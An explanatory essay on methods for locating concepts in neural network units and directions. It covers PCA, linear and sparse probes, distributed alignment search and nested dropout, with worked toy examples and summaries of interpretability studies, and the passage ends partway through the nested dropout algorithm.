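# Ordered and nested representations for locating concepts in neural networks

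## What it means to locate a concept in a network

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the list the previous layer produced. A layer between the input and the output is called a hidden layer. Each position in its list is a hidden unit, and the number a unit takes on a given input is its activation. Large language models have thousands of hidden units in a single layer. Researchers trying to understand such a model want to know which units represent a particular concept, such as the subject of a sentence being plural or a statement being false.

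Concepts are hard to locate in a network because they are usually spread over many units, and the units are numbered arbitrarily, so unit 7 is no more likely to matter than unit 3,000. *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout* (Rippel, Gelbart and Adams, 2014) proposes a training method that orders units by importance, so that the first few encode as much information as they can. A search for a concept can then start with those units, though whether they carry the concept depends on what "carry" means.

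### Layers and codes

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, write a network with one hidden layer of $N$ units as

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j\,\sigma(w_j^{\top}x+b_j).$$

Unit $j$ multiplies the input $x$ by its incoming weights $w_j$, adds a constant $b_j$, and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$ to get its activation. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The outgoing weights $a_j$ set how much the activation contributes to the output. The $N$ activations form a vector, so every input corresponds to a point in an $N$-dimensional activation space.

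An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input. Its encoder maps each data point to a list of hidden unit values, usually shorter than the data point, and its decoder approximates the data point from that list. The list serves as a code for the data, and training requires no labels.

A code is local if each concept has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each concept spreads over many units and each unit takes part in many concepts. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, describe this as a many-to-many mapping between neurons and concepts and trace the idea to work from 1986. Usage varies, and Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, calls a code distributed as long as independent aspects of the input lie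 along different directions, even if the code could be rotated so that each aspect had its own unit.

A direction is a weighted combination of units, treated as a single axis in activation space. The standard example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models use to represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". A single unit is also a direction, with all its weight on one coordinate. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) use "unit" for any scalar function of the input, including directions. The narrower term "hidden unit" means one coordinate.

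### A concept spread over two units

A small example shows most of the difficulty. Let a concept $c$ be +1 or −1, and let a nuisance $n$, a stronger, unrelated property, be +3 or −3, with all four combinations equally likely. Two hidden units hold $x_1=c+n$ and $x_2=c-n$.

| $c$ | $n$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_1+x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +3 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| +1 | −3 | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| −1 | +3 | 2 | −4 | −2 |
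| −1 | −3 | −4 | 2 | −2 |

Suppose an analyst tries to read $c$ from unit 1 with a single threshold. In increasing order, the unit's values are −4, −2, 2 and 4, and the corresponding signs of $c$ are minus, plus, minus and plus. A threshold at 3 misclassifies only the point (−2, 4), and a threshold at −3 misclassifies only (2, −4), so the best accuracy is 75%. A threshold at 0 does no better than chance. Unit 2 behaves in the same way. The sum of the two units equals $2c$, because the nuisance cancels, so its sign always gives $c$.

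The 75% figure depends on the reader as well as on the unit. Unit 1 takes four distinct values, so a lookup table with four entries would recover $c$ from it perfectly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gives a reason to care more about linear readers. The next layer starts with a linear operation, so its units can read a concept stored along a direction in one step, but the network would need extra layers to do what the lookup table does.

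### Why the numbering is arbitrary

The formula for the one-layer network is a sum over units, and the order of terms in a sum doesn't matter, so swapping two units along with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged. *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (2023) credits this observation to Robert Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. A layer of $n$ units has $n!$ such relabellings, or 3,628,800 for ten units. For a network with several hidden layers, the counts for each layer are multiplied together, as *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) explains. A training run arrives at one of these labellings by chance, depending on its random starting weights.

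Linear layers allow much more freedom. If no nonlinearity stands between two weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, then

$$W_2W_1=(W_2R^{\top})(RW_1)$$

for any rotation $R$, an identity that *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) states for adjacent layers of a linear network. One can rotate the hidden activations by any angle and let the next layer undo the rotation. Turning the two-unit example clockwise by 45° gives units that hold $\sqrt2\,c$ and $-\sqrt2\,n$. Now unit 1 alone reads the concept perfectly, and the network as a whole computes what it computed before. So in a linear layer the difference between a local and a distributed code can come down to the choice of coordinates. Autoencoders with a linear decoder have the same problem in a stronger form: Rippel and colleagues point out that any invertible linear map of the code, matched by its inverse in the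 decoder, leaves the solution equally good.

An elementwise nonlinearity, which acts on each unit separately, removes most of this freedom. For the point (4, −2), applying ReLU and then the 45° turn gives $(2\sqrt2, -2\sqrt2)$, while turning first and then applying ReLU gives $(\sqrt2, 0)$. The two operations do not commute, so the next layer can no longer undo the rotation. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), the only invertible linear maps that commute with ReLU are permutations combined with a positive rescaling of each unit.

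Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights doubles the unit's activation but doesn't change the function the network computes. A large activation is therefore poor evidence that a unit matters.

### When a single unit has special status

Elhage and colleagues call a layer's coordinates a privileged basis if something in the architecture, typically an elementwise nonlinearity, makes them different from other directions. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, the hidden units of the MLP blocks (the feed-forward layers) form a privileged basis. The coordinates of word embeddings do not, and in principle neither do those of the residual stream, the running sum to which each block adds its output.

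A privileged basis encourages concepts to line up with units but does not guarantee it, and many units respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues explain this by superposition, in which a network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular. This causes some interference between the features. With more features than units, not every feature can have its own unit.

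In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of individual units that controls whether Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject. Circuits built from MLP activations, taken right after the nonlinearity, were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from MLP outputs, which come one linear map later. With a better method for scoring the units, about 200 MLP activations reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly. They hypothesise that the privileged basis is the reason.

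The residual stream is an intermediate case, where looking at single units is somewhat better than looking at random directions but much worse than looking at the best ones. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched each unit of one language model with the best-correlated unit of another, then repeated the matching after a random rotation of the coordinates. If the coordinates were arbitrary, the rotation would make no difference. The average correlation fell only slightly, from 0.27 to 0.25, but it fell in all twelve pairs of models. Most of the drop seems to come from training, since in randomly initialised models it was about 0.003 and not distinguishable from zero. The best rotation they could find did far better than the original coordinates at matching units to other models and to linguistic features.

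### Readable, needed, sufficient

"The concept is located in these units" can make at least three claims.

- Someone who sees only these units can read the concept from them.
- The network needs these units for the concept: without them, behaviour that depends on it breaks.
- These units suffice: they can produce the behaviour without help from the rest of the layer.

Reading a concept from a network's activations takes a classifier and labelled examples, but testing claims about necessity and sufficiency means intervening on the network as it runs. In an ablation, the experimenter replaces the activations of chosen units with zero, or with their mean over a dataset, and observes what the network can no longer do. In an interchange intervention, the experimenter copies part of the activation from one input into the run on another and checks whether the output changes as it should if that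 part represents the concept.

Suppose the network in the two-unit example outputs the sign of $x_1+x_2$. If we set unit 1 to zero, which is also its mean, the output is correct on two of the four points, the same as guessing. Ablating unit 2 lowers accuracy by the same amount. The network therefore needs both units to do better than guessing, although a new threshold on either unit alone predicts $c$ with 75% accuracy.

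Copying unit 1 from the run on (−2, 4) into the run on (4, −2) gives (−2, −2), and the output flips to −1 even though $c$ was +1 in both inputs. No input produces (−2, −2), and such edits generally risk creating activations that no input produces. Copying the *sum* works better. If we take the sum from (−4, 2), where $c$ is −1, and keep the difference $x_1-x_2$ from the original run on (4, −2), the activation becomes (2, −4). An input does produce this activation, which combines the new concept value with the old nuisance value, and the output changes as it should.

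Geiger and colleagues give a similar example, a linear network with two hidden units that computes the logical AND of two inputs after rotating them by 20°. The network answers every case correctly, but if an analyst copies the value of unit 1 from the run on (true, true) into the run on (false, true), the output stays false. If unit 1 held the first argument, the output would become true. The swap fails because of the choice of coordinates. Once the analyst rotates the hidden pair back by 20°, each coordinate holds one argument and all such swaps succeed.

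A component is sufficient but not necessary for a behaviour if a redundant component can also produce it, and necessary but not sufficient if it depends on another component to produce it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes a small circuit in which restoring one neuron is enough to bring the behaviour back, but corrupting that neuron or either of two other components destroys it. The list of important components an analyst found would therefore depend on which of the two tests they ran.

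Readability is the weakest of the claims as a guide to what a network does. We can add to any network a unit that holds $c$ exactly but has outgoing weights of zero. A classifier can read $c$ perfectly from this unit, even though the unit has no effect on the output. Trained networks contain less extreme examples. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies models that process sequences of nested brackets. Linear classifiers can read the nesting depth, a distance between brackets, and the identity of the most recent open bracket from these models. Removing the directions for depth and distance has almost no effect on performance, but performance collapses when the network's access to the most recent open bracket is blocked.

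*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar result in a full-sized language model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It breaks a classifier for true and false statements into smaller features. Ablating the features that both the classifier and the model's behaviour depend on flipped up to 27% of outputs. The figure was 6% for an equally large set that only the classifier relied on, and 1% for random features. A low classifier score does not prove that a set of units is irrelevant, either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in vision transformers that count objects, replacing the objects' activations in the middle layers changes the answer, even though classifiers recover little about the count from them. At the final layer, classifiers read the count well, but replacing the objects' activations does not change the answer.

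Sometimes all that matters is whether a concept can be read out of a network. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a speech model that may have stored who is speaking. If someone could extract the speaker's identity, that is a privacy problem whether or not the model uses the information.

### Three places to act

An analyst can search a trained network's units and directions without changing the network. Principal component analysis, for instance, sorts directions by variance, and a linear probe is a linear classifier for one labelled concept. The analyst can also freeze the network, record its activations, and fit a separate code with ordered units to them. The most invasive option is to train the network itself so that its hidden units are ordered.

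Only the search and the fitted code describe the original network. Training for order produces a different network, which may solve the task differently. Theiss and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two hidden units on XOR, the task of telling whether two binary inputs differ, and found that the solutions fell into two families that compute different functions. If random starting weights alone can lead to different functions, a new training objective probably can too. Finding a concept in unit 3 of the ordered network is therefore weak evidence of where the original network represented it.

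A fitted code has a weaker version of this problem, since it describes the original network only to the extent that it reconstructs the activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a case where replacing activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a code of 16 million features raised the loss to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. Training for interpretability from the start avoids the reconstruction error, but the paper notes that many attempts to do so have reduced performance.

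Once a layer's units are ordered, an analyst can ask how much of the layer a concept takes up. A prefix is the first $b$ units of the layer, with all later units set to zero. A prefix curve plots how well a reader can recover a concept from the prefix as $b$ increases. For the two-unit example and a linear reader, the curve starts at 75% and reaches 100% at the second unit. After the 45° turn, it is 100% from the first unit on. If the order of the turned units is reversed, so that the nuisance $n$ comes first, the curve starts at 50%, because $n$ carries no information about $c$. The layer as a whole holds the same information in all three cases.

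## Searching a trained network with principal components, probes and learned subspaces

An analyst who does not retrain a network needs another way to order its units, or at least to find a short list of directions. Principal component analysis uses only the activations. Probes also use labels for the concept. Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts from a hypothesis about the algorithm the network follows and tests it by editing activations while the network runs.

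| Method | What the analyst supplies | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Activations | Directions sorted by variance |
| Difference of means | Activations, labels | A score for each unit |
| Linear probe | Activations, labels | One direction and its accuracy |
| k-sparse probe | Activations, labels, a limit k | At most k units and their joint accuracy |
| DAS | A hypothesised algorithm, a layer, a subspace size, the ability to edit runs | A subspace and the share of swaps that work |
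| Boundless DAS | The same, without the size | A subspace, its size and the share of swaps that work |

### Sorting directions by variance

PCA of a layer takes five steps.

1. Run the network on a sample of inputs and record the layer's activation vector each time.
2. Subtract each unit's mean. Many analysts also divide by its standard deviation, so that a unit does not dominate just because its numbers are large.
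3. Compute the covariance matrix, which has the variance of each unit on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of units elsewhere.
4. Find the eigenvectors of this matrix. These are the principal components, and the eigenvalue of each one is the variance of the activations along it.
5. Sort the components by eigenvalue and project the activations onto the first few.

In the two-unit example, unit 1 holds $c+n$ and unit 2 holds $c-n$, where the concept $c$ has variance 1 and the independent nuisance $n$ has variance 9. Each unit has variance $1+9=10$, and their covariance is $1-9=-8$. The eigenvectors are the difference and the sum of the units:

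$$\begin{pmatrix}10&-8\\-8&10\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=18\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}10&-8\\-8&10\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}=2\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first component is the nuisance, with 90% of the variance, and the concept comes last with 10%. An analyst who keeps only the first component loses the concept. Dividing each unit by its standard deviation doesn't help, because the two units already have equal variance. PCA is working as intended, since the difference between the two units is the best single direction for reconstructing the activations. Nested dropout recovers the principal components when the autoencoder is linear, so it would put the nuisance first too.

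PCA finds a concept early when the concept causes most of the variance. *Concept Learning in the Wild* (Shoham, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a case in NeuroSAT, a network trained to predict whether a logical formula is satisfiable. A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to its variables makes every clause true. A clause is a list of literals (variables or their negations) and is true when at least one of them is true. NeuroSAT keeps a vector of 128 numbers for every literal and every clause and updates these vectors over many rounds. Its training data contained formulas with 10 to 40 variables, each labeled as satisfiable or not.

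Shoham and colleagues ran the network for 500 rounds on 8,300 random formulas with 500 to 2,000 variables. The formulas came from three datasets, which differed in the number of clauses per variable and in how the formulas were generated. Within each dataset, the researchers averaged the covariance matrices over rounds and formulas. The first principal component held about 90% of the variance and the second about 8%.

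The sign of a literal's score on the first component gives the truth value that NeuroSAT currently assigns to it. A literal and its negation should get opposite signs, and they did for all but 2.0% to 7.3% of variables, depending on the dataset. The size of the score tracks the variable's support, which is the number of clauses that the variable alone keeps true. Human-designed solvers also use support, because flipping a variable with zero support breaks no clause. The number of times a variable appears in the formula forms a family of arches in the plane of the two components, so no single direction encodes it.

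To get from directions back to units, Shoham and colleagues kept the 16 largest of the 128 entries in each component and set the rest to zero. Most results barely changed. On the formulas with many clauses per variable, for example, the share of supported clauses on the correct side of zero fell from 89% to 87%. One result got worse. After the first round, the full component gives exactly the assignment in which each variable takes the value favoured by its more frequent literal, but the sparse component gives an assignment at a distance of 0.14 to 0.20 from it, apparently as a fraction of the variables.

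The variance split is nearly the same in NeuroSAT (90% and 8%) as in the two-unit example (90% and 10%), but the first component is the concept in NeuroSAT and the nuisance in the two-unit example. An analyst therefore can't tell from the eigenvalues alone whether the first component is the concept. PCA probably works well on NeuroSAT because the network performs a single task and most of what it needs to store is the current assignment. There is less reason to expect the largest component in a general language model to match a concept a researcher cares about.

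Shoham and colleagues also argue that NeuroSAT relies on support. In successful runs on the same formulas, 81% of variables with zero support had scores in the expected range, compared with 60% in failed runs and 46% in runs that ended far from any solution. This fits their argument, but runs that fail for some other reason might also end with more scores outside the expected range. They then trained a simpler network, with 91% fewer weights, to imitate a learned 64-dimensional compression of NeuroSAT's vectors, and it matched NeuroSAT's accuracy. This shows that the vectors contain enough information to solve the task, but it doesn't test the two leading components separately.

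Variance is also a poor guide to how many components to keep. In *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023) studied a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on the ten categories of CIFAR-10. They projected the output of each block onto its first $d$ components and trained three simple classifiers for each $d$, which gives a prefix curve over principal components. In the last three of the eight blocks, two or three components were enough for 90% of the best accuracy. In the second half of the network, the components needed for that accuracy held only 20% to 40% of the variance, so the common rule of keeping 90% of the variance would keep far more components than the task needs.

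In the early blocks, a linear classifier kept improving as Harley and colleagues added low-variance components, up to the full layer, while a nearest-neighbour classifier peaked at around 100 components and then got worse. If one classifier's accuracy levels off or falls as components are added, the remaining components are not necessarily noise. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) lists reliance on large principal components among the criticisms of correlational methods for comparing networks.

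### Reading a labelled concept

A linear probe uses labels to avoid the problem with variance. The analyst records activations on inputs with and without the concept, then fits a weight for each unit so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. The vector of these weights is the concept's direction. The analyst then measures the probe's accuracy on inputs not used in the fitting.

For the two-unit example, take a probe that predicts $c$ by least squares. Each unit has covariance 1 with $c$, so the weights $w$ solve

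$$\begin{pmatrix}10&-8\\-8&10\end{pmatrix}w=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The right-hand side is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2, so $w=(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and the probe outputs $(x_1+x_2)/2=c$ exactly. PCA ranks directions by their eigenvalues, while the least-squares probe divides by them, so the probe can find a low-variance direction as long as the labels identify it.

Ranking units by difference of means takes less computation. For each unit, the analyst subtracts its average activation on inputs without the concept from its average on inputs with it. Both units in the example average +1 when $c=+1$ and −1 when $c=-1$, so they tie with a score of 2. In this case the vector of scores, (2, 2), also points in the right direction.

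The ranking can fail when a unit matters only in combination with another. Suppose three units hold $c+n$, $n$, and a copy of $c$ that has the wrong sign on a random 10% of inputs. Their differences of means are 2, 0 and 1.6. The top two are the first and third units, and the best linear probe on them is right 95% of the time. The first and second units together give $c$ perfectly, but the second has the lowest score of the three. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) notes more generally that methods which score neurons by how they co-occur with a concept do not pick out groups that work together.

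Many researchers rank units by their probe weights instead, but this ranking depends on how the analyst penalises large weights. According to Sajjad and colleagues, an L1 penalty (on absolute values) pushes most weights to zero and leaves a few specialised units, an L2 penalty (on squares) spreads weight over groups of correlated units, and the elastic net combines the two. The ranking also depends on the arbitrary scale of each ReLU unit, since doubling a unit's activation halves the probe weight required for the same effect. Standardising every unit first removes this dependence on scale, and Sajjad and colleagues recommend it for any neuron-level probe.

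Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, limit the probe to at most $k$ units. Finding the best $k$ is hard because there are so many subsets. A layer of 2,048 units has about 2 million pairs and about 300 trillion sets of five. They use two methods:

- Adaptive thresholding trains a probe on many units, keeps those with the largest weights, retrains on those, and repeats with a smaller and smaller $k$.
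- Optimal sparse probing uses an exact algorithm that proves its chosen set is the best one, which is feasible only for small $k$.

Adaptive thresholding produces nested sets, so plotting accuracy against $k$ gives something close to a prefix curve. Optimal sets need not be nested. In the three-unit example, the best single unit is the noisy copy of $c$, but the best pair excludes it. To save computation, both methods first discard units with a small difference of means, so the proof of optimality covers only the remaining units. In the three-unit example, a filter that keeps two units would discard one unit of the best pair.

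Gurnee and colleagues probed the MLP activations of seven Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They looked for over 100 features, ranging from parts of speech to the programming language of a file. In early layers, many features were represented by a sparse combination of units, each of which also responded to many unrelated word sequences. In middle layers, they found units that seem dedicated to one broad feature, such as whether the text is Python code, although they say that current methods can't settle whether a unit responds to only one thing. Larger models used fewer units per feature on average, though some features split into finer ones as models grew and many did not change.

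A unit's errors help identify what it represents. If a unit meant to detect French fires on all French text but also elsewhere, it may respond to several things or to a broader category. If it fires only on French text but misses much of it, it may detect something narrower, such as French nouns. The negative examples used to train a probe also affect which concepts it can distinguish. A probe for politicians trained only on people's names can't distinguish "is a politician" from "is about politics", and one trained on politicians against random words can't distinguish "is a politician" from "is a person".

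Probes characteristically err by reading something that the network doesn't use. Any one-unit probe would select an idle copy of $c$, even though that copy has no effect on the output. The published replies mostly address a related worry, that the probe itself learns the task from its training data. Sajjad and colleagues describe two checks, which are to train the same probe on randomly initialised neurons and to train it on a control task with arbitrary labels, where a probe with little capacity to memorise should fail. Gurnee and colleagues add that a probe restricted to a few units has little room to memorise anything. These replies help with memorisation, but none of them would rule out the idle copy of $c$. Gurnee and colleagues say that rigorous conclusions need follow-up analysis.

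### Choosing units by their effect on the output

Arora and colleagues avoid the idle-copy problem by scoring units on how they affect the output. Their benchmark has four sentence templates. Each example pairs two sentence beginnings that need different verb forms, such as "The parents" ("are") and "The parent" ("is"). They measure $m$, the score Llama 3.1 8B gives the correct verb form minus the score it gives the other form.

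For each unit, they take the change in activation between the two sentences and multiply it by the gradient of $m$, the rate at which $m$ changes with that unit. The gradient comes from a linear approximation of the network around the input. They rank the units by this product on 300 training pairs per template, keep the top $k$, and test the selection on 40 new pairs. The test sets all other units to their mean and computes

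$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(\text{selected units kept})-m(\text{all units at their mean})}{m(\text{full model})-m(\text{all units at their mean})}.$$

A value of 1 means the selected units suffice. A second score, completeness, uses the same formula but ablates the selected units and keeps the rest. It should be close to 0 if the model depends on the selected units.

About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP units (32 layers of 14,336) score almost perfectly on both measures; the figure in the abstract is about $10^2$. The method counts a unit separately at each word position, so the number of distinct units could be somewhat lower.

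This is much stronger evidence than a probe score, but it supports only a narrow claim. The paired sentences differ only in grammatical number, and the test measures only the choice between two forms of one verb. If the means come from the same templates, they also supply everything the sentences have in common. The result indicates that about 200 units carry the singular-plural distinction in these sentences, but the model may well use other units for agreement in ordinary text.

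Arora and colleagues also found some single units with large effects. On most of the 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", scaling one unit in layer 23 changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

### Swapping a learned subspace

DAS also measures effects on the output, but it looks for directions instead of single units. Geiger and colleagues start from a small program that could solve the network's task, then look for a subspace that behaves like one of the program's variables.

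1. Pick a variable in the program, a layer of the network and a subspace size $k$.
2. Draw pairs of inputs, a base and a source. For each pair, run the program on the base, but with the variable set to the value it takes on the source. The result is the target output.
3. Run the network on both inputs and multiply both activation vectors by a rotation matrix $R$.
4. Replace the first $k$ rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate back, and let the network finish its run.
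5. Adjust $R$ by gradient descent to bring the output closer to the target. The network's own weights stay frozen.

In Grant's notation, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with ones for the swapped coordinates and zeros elsewhere, the edited activation is

$$h_{\text{new}}=R^{-1}\big((I-D)\,R\,h_{\text{base}}+D\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big).$$

The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the program's.

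The network in the two-unit example outputs the sign of $x_1+x_2$, and there are 16 pairs of base and source. Swapping unit 1 alone gives the right sign in eight pairs, the wrong sign in four and a tie in four. Swapping the sum gives the right sign in all 16, but so does swapping any direction within about 9° of the sum, because the small amount of the nuisance mixed into the swap isn't enough to flip the sign. A perfect IIA therefore narrows down the direction but doesn't determine it exactly.

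Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on a network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs yes if both pairs match or neither does. The program has two variables, one for each pair, recording whether it matches. In the first layer of a network with 16 units per layer, IIA was 0.88 when they swapped one dimension, 0.97 with two and 1.00 with eight. The best alignment with single units reached 0.73, and a brute-force search over groups of neighbouring units reached 0.60. The DAS scores are the best of three runs, measured on the data used to fit the rotation.

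A subspace can get a perfect score for a variable without storing that variable directly. In a second experiment, a language model judged whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace with an IIA of 1.00 for the variable "the first word implies the second". Geiger and colleagues then trained a second rotation inside that subspace and found that it split into two parts that store the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. Later layers could compute the relation from these stored identities. The same test on the object-matching network stayed at chance, about 0.51, so that network seems to store the relation itself.

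### Learning the size of the subspace

DAS makes the analyst choose $k$. For a layer of 1,024 units, a thorough search would train a separate rotation for every size from 1 to 1,024. Boundless DAS, which Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced, learns the size along with the rotation. Each variable gets a block of rotated coordinates with learned boundaries $b_j$ and $b_{j+1}$, and coordinate $k$ takes a fraction

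$$M_k=\operatorname{sigmoid}\!\Big(\frac{k-b_j}{\beta}\Big)\cdot\operatorname{sigmoid}\!\Big(\frac{b_{j+1}-k}{\beta}\Big)$$

of its value from the source and the rest from the base. The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The temperature $\beta$ sets how sharp the boundaries are, and it shrinks during training. For a block from 0 to 10 with $\beta=1$, coordinate 8 takes 88% of its value from the source and coordinate 12 takes 12%. At $\beta=0.1$ these fractions are essentially 100% and 0%. The soft boundary lets gradient descent move the block's edge, which would be impossible if every coordinate were simply in or out.

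A block that starts at zero is a prefix of learned length. Unlike the units of an ordered layer, the coordinates inside the block have no order, because rotating them among themselves leaves the swap unchanged. A larger block can also be just as accurate as a small one. In the two-unit example, swapping both dimensions copies the whole state, so the output always follows the source and IIA is again 100%.

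Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt told the model to say yes if a price fell between two bounds and no otherwise, and the model was right 85% of the time. They compared four programs that would all solve the task:

| Variables in the program | Best IIA |
|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower bound? | 0.90 |
| The same, and is it below the upper bound? | 0.86 |
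| The midpoint of the two bounds | 0.70 |
| The pair of bounds, stored as one item | 0.72 |

With a random rotation, IIA is about 0.50 for the first two programs and 0.60 for the others, so the gap between the two groups is larger than the difference in their raw scores. A subspace fitted on one pair of bounds worked equally well on a different pair. It also still worked, with an IIA of 0.83, when Wu and colleagues put irrelevant text before the prompt or asked for "True" and "False" instead of yes and no.

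The subspace learned for each variable took up 5% to 10% of the layer's 4,096 dimensions, or roughly 200 to 400. A yes-or-no answer fits in one dimension, so each subspace probably contains much more than the variable.

### Effects that the search creates

The rotation matrix for Alpaca has 16.8 million adjustable numbers. A search this flexible might steer the output through a mechanism that the network never uses by itself. Geiger and colleagues tested this on random, untrained networks. In small ones, DAS could not raise IIA above chance, but it could once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. They conclude that DAS cannot build entirely new behaviour out of random structure. That seems right for the small networks, but the results from the large ones show that DAS can exploit random structure when there is enough of it.

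Reviewers of the Boundless DAS paper raised a similar concern, and Wu and colleagues responded by running the method on a randomly initialised language model of Alpaca's size. IIA reached at most 69%, close to the 66% from always giving the most common answer. They also found subspaces in the random model that pushed its output towards the words "dog" and "give". IIA fell to 0% when they changed the prompts as in the tests above or moved the subspace to a second random model. They think these checks answer the concern, because the subspace in the trained model still works under the same prompt changes.

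The checks rule out accidents of fitting, but not an artefact that works on every input. Suppose a network outputs the sign of $s+4d$, where $s$ equals $c$ and $d$ is always zero. A third unit $r$ also equals $c$, but its outgoing weight is zero. Now take the direction that weights $r$ and $d$ equally, and swap the component along it from a source with $c=-1$ into a base with $c=+1$. The two activations differ along this direction only because of $r$, but the swap changes both $r$ and $d$ by −1. Now $d$ is −1, so the output is the sign of $1-4$, which is negative. The swap succeeds for every pair of inputs, including new ones, so IIA is 100% even though the direction plays no part in the network's normal computation.

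Grant, citing earlier work by Makelov and colleagues, calls directions like $d$ dormant and distinguishes them from directions that have no effect on behaviour, like $r$. In this example, swapping $r$ and $d$ separately reveals the problem, because neither swap changes anything. In a real network, the analyst doesn't know in advance how to split the subspace, which is one reason causal checks need their own protocol.

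### How concept directions form during training

Probes and DAS both assume that a concept corresponds to a consistent direction. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) studies when training produces one. It measures a concept's direction in two contexts, for instance square minus circle among red objects and again among blue ones. The abstraction score $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. In the two-unit example, the direction is (2, 2) whether $n$ is +3 or −3, so $\alpha=1$.

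The score matters because it governs how well a probe transfers. If an analyst fits a probe on red objects and uses it on blue ones, the error rate is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\lVert u\rVert}{2\sigma}\,\alpha\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\lVert u\rVert$ is the distance between the two classes among blue objects and $\sigma$ is the spread of their scores on the probe. With $\lVert u\rVert/2\sigma=2$, the error is 2% at $\alpha=1$, 16% at $\alpha=0.5$ and 50% at $\alpha=0$. A probe can therefore do very well on its own test set and still fail in a new context.

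For a linear network with one hidden layer, Yang and colleagues solve the training dynamics exactly. Let $\nu_x$ be the strength of the interaction between shape and colour in the inputs, relative to the strength of shape itself, and let $\nu_y$ be the same ratio in the training targets. After long training,

$$\alpha_\infty=\frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}.$$

If either ratio is zero, the direction becomes perfectly consistent. With $\nu_x=0.5$ and $\nu_y=0.02$, the score is 0.82. Deeper linear networks reach a higher final score if the targets have a higher abstraction score than the inputs. Networks that start from very small weights can stay close to $\alpha=1$ for a long time before settling at the lower value, so the measured score may depend on when training stopped. With ReLU, the score depends more on the inputs and less on the targets.

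Yang and colleagues also prove that, in very wide networks, two common types of nonlinearity never increase the abstraction score and usually lower it. They tested this on Gemma 4 E2B, an open language model, using 18 bilingual concepts such as English versus Spanish. When they removed the nonlinearity from the MLP block just before the activations they measured, the score rose for all 18 concepts, and probe transfer improved or stayed the same for 17. The average gain in accuracy was only about one percentage point.

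Arora and colleagues got their small sets of units from activations taken right after the nonlinearity, but the theory suggests that directions are more consistent just before it. It may therefore be best to look for individual units after the nonlinearity and for transferable directions before it, although there is still little evidence from real models that directions found before it transfer better.

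## Training hidden units into an order with nested dropout

Nested dropout orders hidden units during training, so the analyst doesn't have to order them afterwards. Rippel and colleagues apply it to the code layer of an autoencoder.

### The algorithm

Let $y$ be an input, $f$ the encoder, $g$ the decoder and $x=f(y)$ the code, a list of $K$ numbers. Before training, the researcher chooses a prefix distribution, which gives each cut-off $b$ from 1 to $K$ a probability $p(b)$. Each training step then goes as follows.

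1. Take a batch of inputs and compute the code for each one.
2. For each input, draw a cut-off $b$ from the prefix distribution.
3. Keep units 1 to $b$ of that input's code and set units $b+1$ to $K$ to zero. The result is the truncated code $x_{\downarrow b}$.
4. Run the decoder on the truncated code to get a reconstruction $\hat y_{\downarrow b}=g(x_{\downarrow b})$.
5. Compute the squared distance between $y$ and $\hat y_{\downarrow b}$, and average it over the batch.
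6. Adjust the weights of the encoder and decoder to reduce this average.

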